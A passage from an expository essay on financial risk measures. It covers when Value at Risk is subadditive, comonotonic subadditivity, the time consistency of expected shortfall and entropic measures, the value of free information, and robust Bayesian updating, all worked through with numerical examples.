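For ordinary financial risks, the evidence supports a much weaker claim. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) proves that VaR is subadditive sufficiently deep in the tail for two assets whose large losses at least approximately follow a power law with a tail index above 1. The assets may depend on one another, provided that their extreme losses are not simply proportional.

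For two independent Pareto losses, the reason is easy to see. When the sum is very large, almost always only one of the losses is responsible. The probability that the sum exceeds x is then about 2x^(−α), so its VaR at a small tail probability is about 2^(1/α) times the VaR of one loss. The sum of the separate VaRs is 2 times that of one loss. The ratio of the combined VaR to the sum is therefore

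2^(1/α − 1).

The factor is 0.63 for α = 3, a typical value for shares, and exactly 1 for α = 1. For α = 0.5 it is 2, as in the Lévy table.

The theorem does not specify how far into the tail VaR becomes subadditive, so Daníelsson and colleagues ran simulations. They drew pairs of returns from Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped and have a tail index equal to their degrees of freedom. In each of 10 million runs, they estimated VaR at 1 per cent from 1,000 simulated days by historical simulation, which takes a value near the bottom of the sorted returns. The table gives the share of runs in which the estimates broke subadditivity.

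| Tail index | Independent returns | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

Most of the failures above a tail index of 1 are estimation errors. With 1,000 days, VaR at 1 per cent depends on about the tenth-worst day, and chance can easily make that day milder for the separate assets than for the pair. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005), the first version of the same work, repeated the exercise with a million days per run. Failures disappeared for tail indices of 2 and above and rose to about half of all runs at an index of 1. A rate of about half is expected at that index because, for independent assets, the true combined VaR equals the sum of the separate VaRs, so which estimate is larger is a matter of chance.

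Daníelsson and colleagues also examined 49,141 pairs of shares from the S&P 500 index, with 5,000 daily returns for each. Under historical simulation, no pairs broke the axiom at a tail probability of 1 per cent, 12 did at 0.5 per cent, and 410, fewer than 1 in 100, did at 0.1 per cent. Fitting a smooth power law to the tail reduced the 410 to 89 or 59, depending on how many observations they used for the fit.

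Shares are a favourable case for VaR, however. The first version lists exceptions, such as currencies with a pegged exchange rate that occasionally devalue, and risky short-term bonds that pay steadily until they default. In one of its examples, two independent assets have normally distributed returns, and each has a 0.9 per cent chance of an additional loss of 10. VaR at 1 per cent is 3.1 for either asset, because the chance of the extra loss is just under 1 per cent. For the pair, the chance of at least one extra loss is about 1.8 per cent, and VaR rises to 9.8, more than the 6.2 obtained by adding the two separate VaRs. Subadditivity fails here even though the average loss is finite and the tails are not heavy in the theorem's sense.

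He and colleagues conclude that VaR and diversification do not conflict, because VaR seems to satisfy subadditivity except when tails are extremely heavy, and then diversification may be undesirable anyway. The example with the extra losses shows that this conclusion is too favourable to VaR. A risk-averse person should spread her money between those two assets, just as she should with the two bonds, yet VaR at 1 per cent rates the diversified portfolio as riskier. He and colleagues reply to such examples that VaR at a smaller tail probability encourages diversification again. This is true but of limited help, since a bank seldom knows in advance which tail probability is safe for its particular mixture of assets.

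How often VaR violates subadditivity is a different question from how often combining risks is harmful. When the average loss is finite, a violation usually means that a single quantile is a poor summary of the risk.

### Requiring subadditivity only for losses that move together

Kou and colleagues propose a weaker axiom that requires subadditivity only for comonotonic losses, which always rise and fall together, such as the losses on a share and on an option to buy it. The axiom doesn't cover losses that can offset each other. VaR satisfies it because the VaR of two comonotonic losses combined equals the sum of their VaRs.

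They ask for subadditivity rather than exact additivity because regulators often use several scenarios. Under the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank capital, banks calculate VaR with data from both normal and stressed periods. As a simplified version of such a rule, suppose a regulator takes the larger VaR of two scenarios, and the losses X and Y move together in both. X has a VaR of £10 in the first scenario and £4 in the second, and Y has £3 and £8. The separate requirements are £10 and £8, which add up to £18. The combined VaR is £13 in the first scenario and £12 in the second, so the joint requirement is £13, and exact additivity would rule out this measure.

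Kou and colleagues argue that a rule regulators impose on every bank should give similar results to banks with similar data. They show that coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses lack this stability, because a single extreme observation can change them by any amount. Instead of expected shortfall, they recommend median shortfall, the median of the losses in the tail, which equals VaR at half the tail probability.

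He and colleagues add a reason from psychology. Suppose an urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. One bet loses $10,000 if the next ball drawn is black, and another loses $10,000 if it is red. Experiments on prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, found that most people prefer a substantial chance of a large loss to a smaller loss that is certain. Most people would therefore rather face either bet than lose $5,000 for certain, so each bet has a risk below $5,000. Together, the bets lose $10,000 for certain, which is more than the sum of their separate risks.

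This gives Watson and Holmes's coin example the reason it lacked for rating each gamble below its expected loss. However, this reason is only descriptive. Many people gamble to escape a certain loss, but that does not make it wise, and pricing both bets this way leads to the sure loss described in the previous section.

For a Bayesian, the weaker axiom drops subadditivity for the wrong risks. Her main objection to subadditivity is that doubling a large loss can more than double the harm, and that objection applies most clearly to losses that move together. Yet the weaker axiom still applies to comonotonic risks, such as two copies of the same bet, and Kou and colleagues keep positive homogeneity as well. The weaker axiom therefore forbids a risk-averse Bayesian's certainty equivalents, while it permits VaR to treat each of the two bonds as riskless.

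## Whether risk-averse plans stay consistent as information arrives

The Bayesian's strongest objection to replacing expected loss with another coherent risk measure is that someone who judges actions by such a measure may choose a plan today and drop it tomorrow after learning something new. This can happen even if she foresaw everything she might learn in between.

### A plan she expects to abandon

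Suppose four states are equally likely. Option A loses £10 in state 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B loses £8 in states 1 and 2 and nothing otherwise. A person who judges by expected shortfall at a tail probability of 0.5 averages the losses in each option's two worst states, which gives £5 for A and £8 for B. She therefore plans to take A.

Before she acts, she will learn whether the state is one of the first two. If it is not, both options cost nothing. If it is, only two states remain, so the worst half of the cases is a single state. A now scores £10 and B still scores £8, so she switches to B.

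| Measure | A before the news | B before the news | A given state 1 or 2 | B given state 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £2.50 | £4.00 | £5.00 | £8.00 |
| Entropic measure, θ = 0.1 per pound | £3.57 | £4.78 | £6.20 | £8.00 |
| Expected shortfall, q = 0.5 | £5.00 | £8.00 | £10.00 | £8.00 |
| Worst case | £10.00 | £8.00 | £10.00 | £8.00 |

The ranking reverses only under expected shortfall. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers B, as one with constant risk aversion θ above about 0.33 per pound does, prefers it both before and after the news. The news only rules out states in which A and B cost the same, and Savage's sure-thing principle already requires her to ignore those states when comparing the two.

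At a tail probability of 0.5, expected shortfall lets her at most double any state's probability. Before the news, she can raise the probability of state 2 from 0.25 to 0.5. The news itself raises it to 0.5, and she can then double it to 1. She becomes fully pessimistic about A only by applying expected shortfall a second time, after the news.

A valuation can even change by the same amount whatever the news. The following example is equivalent to one in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002). A fair coin decides the odds of a position. After heads it pays £10 with probability 97.4 per cent, £2.50 with probability 2 per cent and nothing with probability 0.6 per cent. After tails it pays £10 with probability 99.1 per cent and nothing otherwise. If the position is valued at its average payment in the worst 1 per cent of cases, it is worth £1 after heads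 and £1 after tails, but only 62.5p before the toss. Before the toss, three-quarters of the worst 1 per cent of cases pay nothing and the rest pay £2.50. The £10 payments that raise the average after tails are not among them.

Someone can therefore buy the position from her for 70p today and sell it back to her for 95p tomorrow, however the coin lands. She loses 25p for certain, unless she foresees tomorrow's trade and refuses today's. Subadditivity protects her from a sure loss when all the trades happen at the same time, but not when they happen on two dates.

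### Free information

In the four-state example, she knows in advance that she will switch if she hears the news. She would then lose £8 in the first two states, a prospect that scores £8 today. If she does not hear the news, she will take A, which scores £5. She would therefore pay up to £3 to avoid hearing the news, even though it is free. If she could commit to A beforehand, the news would do no harm.

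An expected-utility maximiser never needs to turn down free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's book.

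The proof takes one line. Let P(e) be the probability of each possible observation e, and let L(a|e) be the expected loss of action a after observing e. Then

Σ P(e) × min L(a|e) ≤ min Σ P(e) × L(a|e),

where each minimum runs over the actions. The left side is her expected loss if she looks first, since she can then choose the best action for each observation. The right side is her expected loss if she must choose one action for all of them.

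The doubtful coin shows how evidence can reduce expected loss. Before any toss, the decision maker accepted the £10 gamble on heads at an expected loss of £5.50. Suppose she can watch one toss before deciding. If it lands heads, which has probability 0.55, she pays £5.70 to avoid the gamble. If it lands tails, the coin can't be two-headed, and she accepts the gamble at an expected loss of £5. Her expected loss from looking first is 0.55 × 5.70 + 0.45 × 5 = £5.385, which is 11.5p less than before.

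Good's theorem assumes agents who maximise expected utility and update by conditioning on what they learn. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don’t Look Now* that it can fail even for such agents. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of these three are even. Her evidence therefore favours even whenever the hand is at an odd position, and odd whenever it is at an even one. Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1. If she looks, she will buy the losing bet, so she does better not to look.

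Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the case is impossible as described. Even if it is possible, the problem arises because her observation is too unclear for her to know what she has learned. With options A and B she knows exactly, and only her attitude to risk makes the information unwelcome.

### Which measures never reverse

Kupper and Schachermayer asked which risk measures avoid such reversals. They consider a person who assigns a risk ρ₀(X) to a loss X today and will assign a risk ρₜ(X) at each later date t, given what she knows by then. Both are monotone and translation invariant, and an empty position has zero risk. The theorem has three further conditions:

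1. Today's risk depends only on the probability distribution of the loss.
2. Today's risk equals today's risk of the later assessment, ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(ρₜ(X)). This is time consistency.
3. Any loss with a positive chance of occurring, and no chance of a gain, has a positive risk.

Expected shortfall fails condition 2 for option A. The later assessment is £10 or £0 with equal probability, which has an expected shortfall of £10 today, while the expected shortfall of A is £5.

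Kupper and Schachermayer proved that only entropic measures satisfy all the conditions. The parameter θ can be any real number or +∞. Zero gives expected loss, +∞ gives the worst case, and negative values describe a person who likes risk. Condition 3 rules out −∞, which would mean judging a loss by its best case. They did not assume subadditivity, positive homogeneity or convexity. Adding either of the first two leaves only expected loss and the worst case, the two measures that Watson and Holmes named as coherent.

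Suppose that an agent will learn X tomorrow and Y, which is independent of X, the day after. Tomorrow she will still regard Y as she does today, so she will assess the total at X + ρ₀(Y). By time consistency and translation invariance, ρ₀(X + Y) = ρ₀(X + ρ₀(Y)) = ρ₀(X) + ρ₀(Y). Since ρ₀ depends only on a loss's distribution, this must hold for all independent losses, whenever they become known. If two bets each lose £10 or nothing on separate tosses of a fair coin, the expected shortfall at 0.5 is £10 for each bet but £15 for the pair, not £20, so expected shortfall cannot be time consistent.

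To complete the proof, Kupper and Schachermayer determine θ from the fee that makes a tiny coin bet acceptable. They then approximate any bounded loss by a long series of tiny bets that stops at a suitable moment. Time consistency lets them derive the price of the whole loss from the prices of the small bets.

The theorem assumes infinitely many dates, with fresh randomness arriving at each. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two dates are enough, though each date still needs a continuous source of randomness.

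Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version without translation invariance. They assume that a larger loss always counts as worse, along with some continuity, and conclude that the measure is the certainty equivalent of some utility function. This covers the person with £100 and logarithmic utility. It may be the more important result for a Bayesian, because expected utility follows from consistency over time without Savage's axioms. But it assumes known probabilities, so it doesn't apply to someone who is unsure of them.

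The worst-case measure satisfies the theorem's conditions, but a person who uses it may still abandon a plan. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that an optimal plan may not stay optimal if some improvements leave the later measures unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she loses £10 or gets to choose between losing £5 and losing nothing. The worst case is £10 whatever she plans to choose, so a plan to lose the £5 counts as optimal today. She will drop that plan if the coin gives her the choice. Of the two coherent measures that satisfy the conditions, only expected loss guarantees that every optimal plan stays optimal.

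Watson and Holmes recommend checking a decision by its worst expected loss over distributions within a fixed divergence C of the model. This measure is coherent and depends only on the distribution of losses. Since it is neither expected loss nor the worst case, the theorem implies that it cannot be time consistent. This does no harm when the measure is used once to examine a decision, but it is a reason not to use it for planning.

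### Evaluating stage by stage

Defenders of coherent measures can restore consistency by working backwards. They first calculate the risk at each possible later point, then apply the risk measure to those results to get today's risk. With expected shortfall at 0.5, option A's risk tomorrow will be £10 or £0, depending on the news, so its risk today is £10. Option B's risk tomorrow will be £8 or £0, so its risk today is £8. She chooses B from the start because its risk is lower, and she never switches.

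Beiglböck and colleagues drop the condition that risk depends only on the distribution of outcomes. They consider it too strong when information arrives over time, because it treats a bet settled tomorrow like one with the same odds settled next year. Their weaker condition lets risk also depend on how the information arrives. Under mild technical conditions, the time-consistent measures are then exactly those calculated stage by stage, using at each stage a measure that depends only on the distribution of the next stage's values. Expected shortfall can be used at every stage, and the resulting measure is coherent.

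Calculating risk stage by stage keeps plans consistent, but it usually makes the assessment more pessimistic. At a tail probability of 5 per cent, it can multiply a state's probability by 20 at each stage, and so by 400 over two stages. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers they spoke to felt that such assessments could be "overly conservative", since risks compound over time. But Iancu and colleagues also show that repeating a measure does not always raise the result. In the example with the 62.5p position, the stage-by-stage calculation gives £1 and is the less cautious one.

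Whether the one-shot and stage-by-stage values agree depends on the set of probability distributions that defines the risk measure. For expected shortfall at 0.5 and four equally likely states, the set contains every distribution that gives no state more than 0.5. One member, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), makes it certain that the state is 1 or 2. Another, (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), makes state 2 certain given that the state is 1 or 2. Combining the first distribution's probability that the state is 1 or 2 with the second's conditional probabilities gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is not in the set. Artzner and colleagues call a set "stable by pasting" if it contains all such combinations, and they state that the two values agree for every loss exactly when the set is stable.

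The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, working with Gilboa and Schmeidler's multiple priors, called the same property rectangularity in 2003. If a set of distributions lacks the property, the missing combinations can be added. Iancu and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest coherent, time-consistent measure that never falls below the original. With the four states, the enlarged set contains every distribution, so expected shortfall becomes the worst-case measure, which gives Wald's minimax rule.

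Recursion also makes the timing of information matter, even when nobody can act on it. Bäuerle and Mundt (2008), in *A Bayesian Approach to Incorporate Model Ambiguity in a Dynamic Risk Measure*, discuss a game of Artzner's in which a fair coin is tossed three times. One bet depends on the last toss and another on whether at least two tosses are heads. The table restates each bet as a £10 loss with probability one half and uses a tail probability of 0.75.

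| Method | Lose if the last toss is heads | Lose if at least two tosses are heads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| Expected shortfall, applied once | £6.67 | £6.67 |
| Expected shortfall at every toss | £6.67 | £7.41 |
| Expected loss for two tosses, then expected shortfall | £6.67 | £5.83 |

The last row follows the pattern of Bäuerle and Mundt's own measure, under which the bet on two heads is safer because the early tosses may already have settled it. If she is cautious at every toss, the same bet is riskier because each toss brings news she can be pessimistic about. Both methods are time consistent, even though gradual news lowers the risk under one and raises it under the other.

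A bank may have reason to care about the timing of news, since early news gives it a chance to raise capital. Artzner and colleagues mention such remedial funding as a reason for studying several periods. A Bayesian would include raising capital among the available actions and count its cost in the losses, but she would see no reason to care about the timing of news she can't use.

Consistency alone does not remove the aversion to information either. Suppose a person applies expected shortfall at 0.5 afresh at each stage. If she refuses the news in the first example, the two stages become one and A scores £5 again, so she will still pay up to £3 to stay ignorant. If she has already committed to A, she will pay up to £5 to avoid news she cannot act on.

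Her aversion to the news disappears if she uses the same rectangular set of distributions whether or not the news arrives. She can then plan to ignore the news, and she carries out whichever plan she judged best. But she must value A at £10 even when no news is coming.

### Learning from data with a set of priors

The same difficulty affects statisticians who use a set of priors. With a single prior, a statistician can find the best plan for all possible data by waiting for the data, updating her prior and choosing the best action then. Textbooks often call this result the main theorem of Bayesian decision theory. *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* (Augustin, 2003) shows that this method can fail to give the best plan if she has several priors, updates each of them and guards against the least favourable one.

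His simplest counterexample is a statistician who admits every prior. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, the wrong treatment puts the patient in hospital for 10 days, and a test identifies the illness correctly 80 per cent of the time. A doctor admits any prior that gives both illnesses some chance. Before the test, her best plan is to follow its result, since the expected loss is then 2 days whichever illness the patient has.

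After seeing the test result, she updates every prior. Some priors were so lopsided that the posterior probability of the illness the test indicates is still close to zero, so following the test now has a worst-case expected loss of nearly 10 days. Tossing a coin between the treatments has an expected loss of 5 days under every posterior, so she does that and ignores the test result.

Most people would say that the plan is right here and the updated choice is wrong. Augustin concludes that updating and optimal decision making no longer coincide when priors are imprecise. His result does not require an extreme set of priors, but the severity of the conflict depends on how extreme the set is. A doctor whose priors all gave each illness at least a 30 per cent chance would follow the test both before and after seeing the result.

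### Whether reason demands consistency over time

Critics have called time inconsistency "a staple of irrational behavior", in the words of Iancu and colleagues. One reply is that a person can avoid it by keeping to her plan. Kupper and Schachermayer mention the economist Mark Machina's work on preferences that violate the independence axiom, and add that such preferences lead to inconsistency, at least if people do not update them adequately. One way to update them is to keep comparing whole plans after the news arrives, including their outcomes in states that did not occur. A person who does this with options A and B still compares £5 with £8 and keeps A. The doctor follows the test for the same reason. Neither has a reason to avoid free information.

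If she follows her plan, her choice depends on possibilities she now knows to be false. Suppose another person with the same attitude to risk never considered states 3 and 4 possible. This second person faces the same two states and the same losses, but she scores A at £10 and B at £8 and takes B. A Bayesian will ask why the two should choose differently when everything that can still happen to them is the same. The one who follows her plan can answer that she accepted a risk earlier, and that her choice now is part of how she dealt with it. The dispute is then about whether past risks can matter to a present choice, which Savage's sure-thing principle rules out.

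Others still let the decision maker reassess risk later but require a weaker form of consistency. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies an entropic measure whose θ may change over time. The measure is fully time consistent if θ stays constant. If θ never rises, it is "rejection consistent", meaning that she rejects today any position she is sure to reject tomorrow. If θ never falls, it is "acceptance consistent", meaning that she accepts today any position she is sure to accept tomorrow.

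Expected shortfall passes only the test about rejection. She can keep the probabilities of the news unchanged and use the worst distribution after each piece of news, without raising any state's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Today's expected shortfall is therefore at least the average of tomorrow's, so if tomorrow's is certain to be positive, today's is positive too. But she can still reject a position that she is sure to accept tomorrow. If the 62.5p position is offered at 80p, she refuses it today, although tomorrow she will value it at £1 whatever the coin shows. Expected shortfall therefore fails even the weaker standard, because it makes her too cautious today.

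Shapiro and Li make a plan consistent in another way. They start with a plan that no other plan beats in every outcome, and construct later risk measures under which it remains optimal. For each rival plan, they look only at outcomes in which the chosen plan does at least as well, and measure how much worse the rival does there, so the chosen plan always scores zero and no rival scores less.

In the four-state example, the recipe supports A after the news because B costs £8 more than A in state 1. It would equally support B, because B costs £2 less than A in state 2. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that the later measures depend on the plan and on more than the distribution of losses. A person who adopts these measures will never want to change her mind, but they don't help her decide which plan to make.
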